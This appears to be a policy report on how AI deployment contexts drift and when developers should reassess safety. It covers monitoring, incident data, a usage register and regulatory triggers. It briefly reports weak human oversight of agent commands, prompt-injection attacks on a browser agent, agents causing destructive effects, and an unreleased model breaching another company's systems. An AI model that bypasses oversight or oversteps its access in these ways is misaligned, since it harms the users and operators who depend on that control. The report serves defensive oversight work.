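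Sandboxes reduce the number of decisions people have to make. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that automatically approving commands inside a sandbox cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. But the work often needs something outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance," since each new capability needs configuring. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes had blocked software tests and builds, and that repeated requests to rerun commands without the sandbox pushed users to turn it off. A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it.

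Classifiers require less effort from users but give them less control. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed designs and five commercial agents. The commercial products' only alternative to frequent prompts was often an automatic reviewer that users had little or no control over. Anthropic reports that, among business customers who adopted auto mode, users of the mode submitted about 25% more code changes for review, but more productive programmers may have been quicker to adopt it. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

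If a person must approve some actions, asking about fewer can be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modeling a reviewer who gets tired. For a rough illustration, suppose that an agent runs 200 commands and ten are dangerous. If it asks about all of them, and the reviewer catches 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, the average is

0.25 × 17% + 0.75 × 5% = 8%

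so the reviewer catches 0.8 of the ten. If software instead picks out 20 suspicious commands, including eight of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer stays at 17%, they catch about 1.4. The numbers of commands are invented, and the catch rates come from Anthropic's experiment. Asking less often does better here, but most of the dangerous commands still run.

Another approach is to require confirmation only for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls made through its API were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that made 500 calls would ask for confirmation about four times, few enough for someone to read each request carefully.

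The software first has to identify which actions are irreversible. Yan built a classifier that sorts tools by consequences such as spending or deleting, and tested it with simulated user rules against each type of action. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the tools that the rule didn't cover. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Many of the tools were deliberately difficult to classify, so the error rates might be lower in ordinary use.

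Making more actions reversible avoids some of these decisions. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect what each command did and undo it. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and corrected the damage. The user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, the success rate stayed at 99% with fewer interruptions for the user.

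Undoing a change doesn't help once an agent has read a secret and sent it to somebody, so YoloFS asks for permission before the agent opens sensitive files. It covers only files, so it wouldn't cover a payment or an email sent through another service.

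## How can anyone tell that the conditions of use have moved?

A user can switch off an agent's approval prompts in seconds, and the developer that assessed the model may never notice. To detect this kind of change, the developer needs a register of the assumptions its safety claim depends on, with a way to check each one.

### A register with four entries

Suppose a developer runs a consumer chatbot and also sells API access to the model. Its register might contain these entries, whose thresholds are invented for illustration.

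| Assumption of use | Measure | Threshold | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few minors use the adult product | Estimated share of weekly users under 18 | 2% | Head of the consumer product |
| Emotional conversations are uncommon | Share of sampled conversations in which someone seeks emotional support | 4% | Mental health safety team |
| Few products are in sensitive fields | Share of API traffic from products for children, patients or borrowers | 10% | Team that approves business customers |
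| People check most of what agents do | Share of action-tool calls that no person approved | 30% | Head of agent products |

Anthropic says in its *Voluntary Commitments* that it adjusts its risk assessment as it learns how people use its models. A register would also set in advance how large a change requires a response, and the owner would have to act when the measure crosses that threshold.

The threshold should come from the safety claim. In the earlier example, most conversations caused 1 harm per million, those in group B caused 50, and the developer had promised fewer than 3 on average. If emotional conversations are group B and w is their share, the promise holds while

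(1 − w) × 1 + w × 50 < 3, or w < 2/49 ≈ 4.1%

The owner has to start the new assessment before then. If the share grows by 0.3 points a month and the assessment takes three months, it should begin when the share reaches about 3.2%.

The owner also has to allow for the detector's errors, as with OpenAI's estimates of distress. If a classifier catches 90% of emotional conversations and wrongly flags 2% of the others, a true share of 4.1% will appear as 5.6%, and an owner who relies on the raw figure will raise the alarm too early.

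### Classifying conversations without reading them

People send chatbots millions of messages a day, many of them private, so staff can't simply read a sample and count. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study use without showing the conversations to its analysts. Anthropic now calls it Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wants done, and leaves out personal details.
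2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar answers into clusters.
3. Software discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, and a further check removes any that contain private information.
5. Software arranges the clusters into broader categories that analysts can browse.

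In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49. To validate the system, they compared 200 conversations with their summaries and found 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left some requests out. They also checked 5,904 cluster assignments by hand, and on average 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. They then generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and the system put 94% of them in the correct category out of 20. On a similar set about harmful subjects, the figure was 84%.

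These results support using the system to measure what people ask about, but not using it for the register's entry on emotional conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the accuracy figures apply only to topics, because nobody validated questions about a user's emotional state or the model's behavior. A model required to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however small. Cluster sizes can also change when the system runs again on the same data. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring how common something is with a question that has fixed answers, including one for "nothing notable".

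The developer would still have to check those answers against real conversations, which is hard when nobody is allowed to read them. Outside researchers who used the system tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some questions worked well there but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. A developer could instead ask some users for permission to read their chats, although people in distress may be less likely to agree.

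Classifying conversations gives a good picture of how people use a consumer product. It reveals much less about who the users are, since their age or health appears only if they mention it, and nothing about what they do after the conversation.

### Monitoring for abuse

Anthropic removes some of the system's privacy protections when it looks for abuse. It keeps small clusters, and a few authorized staff can trace results back to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues describe a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them.

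The same method can help after a model gains a new tool. When Anthropic released a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer, the company ran the system on a large sample of conversations that used this ability and refined its safeguards based on the results. Staff also compare the system's rating of how concerning each cluster is with how often the ordinary safety classifiers flag it. The comparison showed that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

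Abuse monitoring can reveal changes in uses and tools, as well as groups of accounts working together. But it targets people who break rules, so it could miss a rise in lonely users who talk to the chatbot for six hours without breaking any.

### Evidence from outside the developer

Downstream developers know things about the product, its tools and its supervision that the model's supplier can't see. A toy company could report every few months how old its customers' children are, what persona the toy has and how long conversations last. These reports would be the best evidence for the register's entry on sensitive fields. But a company may leave out facts that could make it lose access to the model, as FoloToy lost access to OpenAI's. The supplier could check some reports by buying the product and testing it.

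Incident databases collect public reports of harm. They are useful for learning how tools, permissions and supervision failed together, as in the 290 reports about coding agents that Zhong and colleagues collected. They can also reveal an assumption that nobody had written down. They are poor at measuring change, because

number of reports = amount of use × harm rate × chance that someone reports the harm

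and a doubling of reports could come from any of the three.

Surveys can cover users of every product and record their ages, so they are good evidence about minors. But they are slow, and a parent may not know which model a toy uses.

Outside audits examine the finished product as a user would experience it. PIRG's tests of toys and the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of parental alerts found failures that usage counts and tests of the model alone would have missed. The tests couldn't measure how many people those failures affected.

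Outside researchers can also study a company's own data. In 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, design studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. The Stanford team found that over half of Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential work, more than earlier research had suggested. A developer that assumed people do such work themselves would need to revisit that assumption. The teams received only summaries, all from consumer accounts. Anthropic altered or removed less than 5% of the categories in each study but could not otherwise block findings it disliked. It also found the process slow and expensive, so such studies can't yet replace regular monitoring.

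### Practical drift in aviation

Safety engineers use the term "practical drift" for a system gradually becoming riskier while it seems to work well. Operators make small compromises between safety and performance, keep them because no accident follows, and add more, until the system runs at a higher risk than anyone approved. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) propose detecting this drift by repeatedly comparing measured safety performance with an approved baseline, an approach they call dynamic assurance.

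Their example is an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to steer along a runway's centerline. The accident to avoid is the aircraft running off the side of the runway. The safety case lists the events that could lead to this, such as obscured markings, and the barriers that should prevent it. For each barrier, engineers choose an indicator, which consists of a quantity to measure, a threshold, and the number of operations or hours over which to measure it.

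One barrier switches off the neural network's guidance when its position estimates can't be trusted. Suppose that it worked in 24 of 32 tests before deployment, or 75%. To free the runway sooner, the operator later lets the network guide the aircraft for longer before switching it off. In the next ten operations, the barrier fails four times by the original standard. Combining the old and new results gives

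(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) ≈ 71%

The engineers put this figure, and a new estimate of how often the markings are obscured, into their model of the accident. The accident's probability rises from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 operations. The risk ratio (current risk divided by baseline risk) is therefore about 1.5, although the accident stays in the same official risk category. If the operator also delays emergency braking, the probability rises to about 24 per 100,000, or 15 times the baseline. Even at that rate, the chance of completing 1,000 operations without an accident is 79%, so an accident-free record of that length would be weak evidence that the risk had not risen.

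The engineers keep counting failures by the original standard after the operator has relaxed it. A developer could do the same in its register. If it makes automatic approval the default, it should keep counting the actions that no person approved, including those a classifier approved.

Denney and Pai distinguish practical drift, which comes from changes inside the system, from drift in its environment. Context drift includes both. A company that loosens an agent's permissions changes the system, and children who start using a chatbot change its environment. Denney and Pai's example also includes both kinds of change. The estimated chance of obscured markings rose from 5% to 6.7%, and this rise contributed more to the first increase in risk than the weaker barrier did.

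### Adapting the method to language models

A developer may never learn that its chatbot encouraged someone's delusion, whereas anyone can see that an aircraft has left the runway. Aviation authorities also set a maximum probability for such accidents, but there is no generally accepted limit on how often a chatbot may encourage delusions. The developer would have to count earlier failures, such as a missed referral to a crisis line or a dangerous command that a user approved. It can measure some of these with planted tests, as Anthropic did when it showed professional testers a fake dangerous command.

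The calculation also assumes that tests before deployment resemble real operation. Averaging results from deliberately difficult conversations with results from ordinary use would give a meaningless figure. Developers could instead repeat the same difficult test at regular intervals and track ordinary use separately.

A large set of old tests can also hide a recent change. If the engineers had run 3,200 tests instead of 32, the estimate would have fallen to 71% after 1,000 operations at the new failure rate, instead of ten. The context in which a model is used can change within weeks when it has millions of users, so its developer should compare recent weeks with the baseline rather than average over the model's whole history.

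The risk ratio would be useful even though nobody knows the true rate of most harms from chatbots. If a detector misses half of the harmful conversations both before and after a change, and raises few false alarms, the ratio will still be about right. It will be wrong if the new users express distress in ways the detector doesn't recognize.

Someone also has to watch the total. Suppose that emotional conversations rise to 3.5%, below their threshold, while the harm rate in them rises from 50 to 70 per million because agents now act on more of the advice unattended. The average becomes

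0.965 × 1 + 0.035 × 70 ≈ 3.4

which breaks the promise of fewer than 3, even if the share of unattended actions is also below its own threshold.

### A trial with the UK's financial authorities

Governments can watch for new tools without seeing anyone's conversations. Stein's census of public MCP tools was also part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities to get early warning of agents that can make payments. The trial grew out of a collaboration between the AI Security Institute and the Bank of England.

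A model sorted servers by how much they let an agent do: view payment information, create a payment request, pay through a service such as Stripe, or send money directly. Human reviewers agreed with its labels 83% of the time. Stein found rapid growth in servers that can make payments and a trend toward cryptocurrency, where a mistaken payment may be hard to reverse.

The method's main advantage is speed. A tool for using a Coinbase cryptocurrency wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025, three months before the official version, while surveys of regulated companies had not yet recorded such wallets. Stein proposes using repositories to decide where to look, then interviews and usage data to learn what companies are doing.

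The count doesn't show whether agents move any money, or how much. It also leaves out general browser tools, which can buy something on almost any shopping site. The method would stop working if agents wrote their own tools as needed, which may happen soon. By February 2026, 62% of newly published servers showed signs that an AI coding agent had helped to write them.

Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that financial companies did not yet seem to use agents in a way that threatened the whole financial system, but that the risk could grow rapidly. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee has asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. The Bank surveys companies' use of AI every two years, which is infrequent given how fast payment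 tools are growing. According to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*, Breeden has also said that having a person oversee every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic". If so, the register's entry on unattended actions would be one of the first to cross its threshold.

### Blind spots

When people download a model's weights and run them on their own computers, the developer doesn't see their conversations and can't tell who uses the model or with which tools. It has to rely on surveys, public repositories and incident reports. A worst-case test before release, like the one Wallace and colleagues ran on gpt-oss, therefore matters more for these models.

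Some business customers also leave no records with the developer. Under zero data retention, the developer analyzes prompts and answers and then discards them, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains. It therefore can't connect requests that someone has spread over several sessions or accounts. Starting with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic kept these customers' data for 30 days, which many companies in regulated industries found hard to accept.

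Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a compromise in September. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's automated systems search it for serious misuse and stolen passwords. Alerts go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations. OpenAI had introduced a similar scheme, Private Safety Processing, a month earlier, according to The Stack and *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

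This should help a bank notice a stolen employee login. It would be less useful for the register, because the system looks for misuse and reports it to the bank. If a hospital began using an office assistant to advise patients, nobody would be misusing the model, and Anthropic might not learn of the change unless the hospital reported it.

Companies can also hide their users' ages without meaning to, as makers of AI toys usually do. Toy makers could fix this by sending an age range with each request.

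Finally, some harms are too rare to appear reliably in a sample. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week. Requests that broke its election rules appeared in about 0.002% of them, which would be about five conversations. With a count that small, the true rate could be anywhere from a third of the estimate to more than double it. A harm that occurs once in a million conversations would be missing from 78% of samples this size. If it did appear, it would normally be discarded under the privacy rules because its cluster would be too small. To find it, the developer has to search all its traffic for that particular harm, so it must already know what to look for.

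### The privacy objection

Closer monitoring usually means companies store and analyze more of what people tell a chatbot. Stored conversations can leak, and people who expect monitoring may keep quiet about suicidal thoughts. Companies vary widely in how long they keep conversations. Anthropic keeps data for five years if consumers let it train on their conversations, according to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). These terms don't cover business customers.

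Publishing only summaries reduces the risk to privacy but doesn't remove it. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Anthropic's system on artificial medical chats and showed that the system's layers of protection can fail to keep private information out of the summaries. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, questioned how practical the attack was, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the summaries released to outside researchers, and couldn't. Annamalai and colleagues object that this audit assumed too weak an attacker. The audit is good evidence about one release of data, but it can't guarantee that later releases will be safe.

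Limits on monitoring can also loosen. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues wrote that one of the system's protections was that it did not support analysis by geography. By October 2026, Anthropic was using the system to report what people in the United States ask about elections. The newer analysis may be harmless, but users can't rely on a limit the company is free to change.

A lack of monitoring can also hurt users, which is the best reply to the objection that monitoring invades their privacy. Before OpenAI began searching conversations for signs of distress, its users had more privacy in that respect, but the company had little idea how many of them needed better answers.

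Much of the register also needs only totals, which are easier to protect than written descriptions. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that one person's data can barely affect a published result. A company can provide this guarantee for a count by adding random noise. If each person contributes at most one conversation, noise with a standard deviation of about 14 gives a strong guarantee. A 4% share of 250,000 conversations is 10,000, so the noise would make no practical difference. Tamkin and colleagues found such guarantees hard to apply to their system because it produces detailed descriptions. The noise protects only what the company publishes, since its software still has to process each conversation.

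This solution doesn't work for rare harms, because the same noise would hide a count of five. A developer could measure the share of emotional conversations even if it deleted each conversation right after classifying it. But catching one person who spreads a cyberattack across several accounts requires keeping records that lead back to that person.

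## What changes call for a new safety assessment, and who must do it?

A developer that finds that an assumption about how its model is used does not hold still has to decide whether to reassess the model. Laws, codes and company policies partly settle this in advance through reassessment triggers, which are changes that require someone to revisit the safety assessment. Most of these rules concern catastrophes, so a product can become much more dangerous for a child without triggering a reassessment.

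### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the most detailed triggers for a new assessment. It is the part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice that covers the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting expected it to be relevant to about 5 to 15 companies.

Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a Model Report for the EU's AI Office. Under Measure 7.3, the signatory must explain its assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into AI systems. Under Measure 7.2, it must justify why the model's risks are acceptable and list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would fail. For example, if the justification relies on people approving an agent's actions, the list might include a classifier taking over most of the approvals.

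Measure 1.2 requires further checks throughout the model's life, at trigger points that the developer chooses and justifies. The trigger points can be based on time, computing power, the stage of development, user access or affordances (what a model's surroundings let it do). For example, a company might repeat its prompt injection tests whenever it opens a browsing feature to ten times as many people. The checks can be light, such as an automated test. If the results are worrying, the developer broadens the assessment or repeats the whole process.

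The developer must also monitor the model after release, under Measure 3.5. The suggested methods include collecting user feedback, recording breaches of the model's use restrictions, and watching software repositories for patterns of use, much as Stein did with MCP servers. The developer must monitor the model inside any products it runs itself. The chapter has no equally specific duty for products that other companies build, though it encourages information-sharing agreements with those companies.

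Measure 7.6 requires a new version of the Model Report when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification. The measure gives five examples:

- One of the conditions that the developer listed in advance has come true.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, for instance because it has more tools.
- The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed materially.
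- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

The example about use and integration describes context drift almost exactly. An update requires a full assessment, in which the developer identifies and analyzes the risks, decides whether they are acceptable, and adds safeguards if they aren't. The developer can keep the parts of the old assessment that still apply, as Picardi and colleagues proposed for safety cases. If the risks have become unacceptable, the developer may have to restrict access to the model or recall it.

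The chapter doesn't define "materially" with a number, so a developer could decide that a rise in minors from 2% to 4% of users is immaterial, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise. Thresholds in a register would make it harder to dismiss such a rise, because the developer would have to set them before knowing which answer was convenient.

### Changes that a developer makes and changes that it discovers

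When a deliberate change to a model triggers an update, the developer must finish the full assessment before releasing the change. Otherwise, it should finish within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for an update. The European Commission gives no reason for the distinction, but the likely reason is that a developer controls when it releases its own changes. It can hold back a feature until it has tested it, but it can't finish an assessment before teenagers start using its chatbot if it only learns about them afterward.

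This arrangement gives a developer that monitors poorly more time, because the period starts only when it becomes aware of the change. Suppose a chatbot has N conversations a day, and a change of use adds ΔR harms per conversation. If the developer takes D days to notice and A days to reassess and fix the problem, then

extra harm = N × ΔR × (D + A)

In the earlier invented example, average risk rose from 1.98 to 5.90 harms per million conversations. With 10 million conversations a day, that is about 39 extra harms daily. If the developer takes 60 days to notice and 30 to respond, about 3,500 extra harms occur, two thirds of them before the "reasonable" period begins.

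It is also unclear whether adding a tool is a "change to a model", since the weights stay the same. If it isn't, a developer could release the tool before finishing its assessment. The stricter reading seems better, because Measure 7.6 lists additional tools as a way for a model's affordances to change, and the chapter calls for interpreting its measures in light of their purpose. A developer also controls the timing of its own new tool as fully as the timing of a retrained model. The same reasoning applies to loosening a default permission, such as by allowing automatic approval in a coding agent, although calling that a change to the model is harder to justify.

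Business customers also make deliberate changes, but the developer may learn of them only from the press unless it asks customers about their plans when they sign up.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI's policy on severe harms, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability not addressed in OpenAI's existing safeguards report (section 3.2). One example is "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model", such as releasing the weights or adding significant new features, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases.

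This trigger explicitly covers changes of context, but all its examples are things OpenAI does itself. Teenagers signing up does not count as a new deployment, and a toy company's product probably doesn't either. The policy also covers only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2025 version moved persuasion to other OpenAI policies.

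Section 3.2 may soon change, because OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had determined that its upcoming system Astra might have reached a critical level of cybersecurity capability, and another unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

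OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations. It did not replace the older policy, which OpenAI (2026) called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework largely follows the EU Code on updating Model Reports, but differs in two ways that matter for context drift. Its example of a changed integration covers only OpenAI's own systems, whereas the Code includes integrations into anyone's. Under the framework, OpenAI also won't consider a six-monthly update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, while the Code's exemption requires the model's tendencies and affordances to be unchanged as well.

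If a model gains a tool for making payments, its capabilities may stay the same, so OpenAI's wording would not require an update that the Code does. The document is a public summary and OpenAI has committed to the Code itself, so the difference may just be loose drafting. Staff who worked from the summary could still fail to make the required update.

Anthropic relies more on a schedule. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes an extra analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. New users, tools and integrations don't trigger an extra analysis, but the scheduled report must discuss noteworthy changes in the company's safeguards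 since the previous report.

A scheduled review, unlike a triggered one, happens even if nobody has noticed a change. If changes happen at random times and reviews are six months apart, the average wait between a change and the next review is three months. But the review only helps if it covers the kind of harm that has become more likely, and Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks. The company deals with other risks through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

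The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also provide for revising a safety case after release, but they require a safety case only for models that reach certain critical capability levels. Such policies typically specify when to test models, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to evaluate them during training, before deployment and after it. The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules.

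| | Regular review | Trigger between reviews | New users and other companies' products |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | A materially undermined justification | Count if they affect systemic risk |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No fixed interval | A new deployment, or a significant change in deployment conditions | Not among the examples |
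| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | A decision every six months on whether to update | A materially undermined justification | Changed use counts, but the example of integration covers only OpenAI's systems |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Every three to six months | A significantly more capable or riskier model | Wait for the next report |

### California's law and the EU's AI Act

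California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

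The law ties new reports to modifications of the model, so a new group of users doesn't require one, and a new tool probably doesn't either. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet this requirement too. But in the framework, OpenAI commits to updating Model Reports only for models covered by the EU's AI Act, and it doesn't define a substantial modification. The law also defines a catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

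The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems with high-risk purposes, such as deciding who gets a loan. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a later change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

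A change of purpose can also shift responsibility to another company. Suppose a bank starts using a general office assistant to score loan applicants. This turns the assistant into a high-risk system, so under the Act the bank counts as its provider and must carry out the conformity assessment. The original provider must normally give the bank the information and technical help it needs, unless that provider had clearly ruled out turning the assistant into a high-risk system.

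This rule requires the company that changed the context to do the new assessment, which makes sense because the bank knows who its applicants are and what happens to those it rejects. But the rule applies only to purposes the Act classifies as high-risk. The bank also doesn't become responsible for the underlying model's systemic risks just by writing a new prompt.

The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under the version passed in 2024, the rules for most high-risk systems would apply from August 2026, and the rules for those in regulated products such as toys from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

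### What companies have done about new features

On February 2, 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, a ChatGPT feature that browses the web for many minutes and writes a report. At first, only subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could use it. OpenAI published a system card on February 25, when it opened the feature to many more subscribers. The card covers risks that browsing adds, such as prompt injection and collecting personal information from scattered websites.

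OpenAI tested deep research before launching it but didn't publish the safety assessment until three weeks after launch, so the first users couldn't read about the risks when deciding what to trust it with. The case is only partly context drift, because OpenAI had trained a version of its o3 model specifically for browsing.

Anthropic's browser extension is a closer match. In August 2025, the company began letting 1,000 subscribers use Claude to act inside the Chrome browser. It reported that test attacks using hidden instructions succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. Anthropic kept the trial small while it worked on these defenses, which is how a trigger based on user access should work. But it published the results in the product announcement, so a customer who read only the model's system card would have missed them.

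A new product may lead a developer to run a safety assessment that it should have run earlier for its existing users. OpenAI first published system card tests for minors in the same month it released ChatGPT for Teens, years after teenagers began using ChatGPT. The timing suggests that OpenAI's product plans led to the tests, although lawsuits and pressure from legislators may have contributed.

Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined had no system card of their own, and often no rule required one. For example, none of these rules clearly required HubSpot to publish safety tests of Breeze, its platform for sales and customer service agents. HubSpot didn't train the model, and answering customers' questions isn't normally a high-risk purpose under the AI Act.

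### Teenagers, a toy and a payment tool

The table shows how the rules apply to three changes, assuming the model's weights stay the same and its developer has signed the EU Code.

| | A surge of teenage users | A toy built on the model | A new payment tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Update if the surge undermines the case on systemic risk | Update if the toy undermines the case on systemic risk | The same, before release if the developer adds the tool |
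| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Probably no trigger | Probably no trigger | A trigger only if the tool could bring a tracked danger |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No extra analysis | No extra analysis | No extra analysis |
| SB 53 | No new report | No new report | Probably no new report |
| AI Act's high-risk rules | No change of purpose | May apply to the toy company | Don't apply to shopping alone |
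| Best placed to act | The developer | The toy company | Whoever connects the tool |

Suppose that teenagers grow from 2% to 8% of the users of a chatbot for adults. The developer's monitoring should detect this clear change in the model's use, but the Code requires an update only if the change undermines the developer's reasons for accepting the model's systemic risks. The systemic risks that OpenAI addresses are weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, and none of these depends much on how many users are teenagers.

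The Code also tells developers to look for other systemic risks, so a company could include harm to young people's mental health. It would have a good argument for leaving that harm out, though. The European Commission's chapter emphasizes that systemic risks must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker chatbot can also give a depressed teenager bad advice.

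Under the Code, a developer that suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model led to someone's death must report this to the AI Office within ten days. For serious harm to a person's physical or mental health, the deadline is 15 days. Either kind of incident is also a listed ground for updating the Model Report, so a single death could start a reassessment even though the arrival of a million teenagers did not. California's definition of a catastrophe requires a single incident, so it wouldn't cover 60 suicides in 60 different homes. Laws on minors and chatbots may require protections in such cases, but they don't generally require the developer to redo its safety assessment.

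The toy company chooses the toy's audience and persona, so it is best placed to test the toy with both. Under the AI Act, it is responsible for the toy as an AI system, while the supplier remains responsible for the model. The Act's high-risk rules apply only if the AI is a safety component or is itself the regulated product, and if EU toy law requires an outside body to check the toy. Toy makers can often certify their own products by following official standards, so a talking bear may fall outside the high-risk rules, though ordinary product safety law still applies.

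Under the Code, a material change in a model's integrations may be a reason for the supplier to update its report. But a toy bear that tells a child where the knives are kept endangers individual households, so it is unlikely to undermine a case about systemic risk. The supplier can enforce its usage policy, as OpenAI did when it suspended FoloToy, but none of these rules clearly requires it to test how its model talks with five-year-olds.

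What the developer knows about the payment tool depends on who connects it. If the developer adds the tool to its own product, the developer knows about the change in advance and can test it. Even then, a tool for buying groceries would probably not trigger OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because it has little to do with biological weapons, hacking or self-improving AI. If a shop connects the tool to its own chatbot, the shop knows the spending limits and refund rules, but the developer may not. If a user installs a payment server that somebody has published, the developer hasn't changed anything and may never find out.

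Users won't write safety assessments, so in that last case the company behind the application has to build in protection, for example by requiring confirmation of every payment. A thousand mistaken purchases of $200 each would cost $200,000, far below any catastrophe threshold. But a flaw in one popular agent could conceivably cause five million of them at once, which would cost $1 billion. Payment tools therefore aren't automatically outside these rules, though a developer could reasonably conclude that most payment tools are outside them.

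The developer usually decides for itself whether a change is large enough to call for a new safety assessment. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a Risk Report is adequate. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if the report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information, or if a separate trust that helps govern the company requests one. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and leadership has the final say.

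The European Commission's chapter adds some separation of duties. An executive such as the head of product may own a risk, but somebody who isn't responsible for the product must support and monitor how the company manages it. This matters for a register of assumptions because the head of a consumer product who has to report that too many minors are using it may lose sales as a result. The AI Office provides a further check. It receives updated Model Reports, normally without redactions, within five business days of their confirmation, but it can't check an update that the developer decided not to write.

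### Is frequent reporting a waste of effort?

AI companies object that frequent reporting isn't risk-based. A fixed deadline applies whether or not anything has changed, and the staff who write a routine report on an old model could be testing a new one. Rushed tests can also be worse than late ones, because they can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 the company finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It said the delay had produced better evaluations, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation", meaning hurried attempts to draw out the most that a model can do.

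This is a reasonable concern, but Anthropic was judging a deadline it had set for itself, and a three-day delay doesn't show that an extra three months is safe. The company has since returned to a range of three to six months, but the range now applies to reports on its overall risks instead of a fixed round of tests.

The Code is also less rigid than the objection suggests. Developers can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed, or if they will release a more capable model within a month. They can reuse old results that still apply and sometimes cover several models in one report, while small companies can give less detail. These exemptions reduce unnecessary work, but they depend on the developer knowing that nothing has changed, which it can't know if it never checks which tools people have connected.

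A simple calculation shows when a fixed interval makes sense. Let C be the cost of a review, λ the number of times per month that an assumption fails without anybody noticing, and L the monthly harm from each failure until a review catches it. If reviews are T months apart, a failure lasts T/2 months on average. The total monthly cost is then about

C/T + λLT/2

which is lowest when

T = √(2C / λL)

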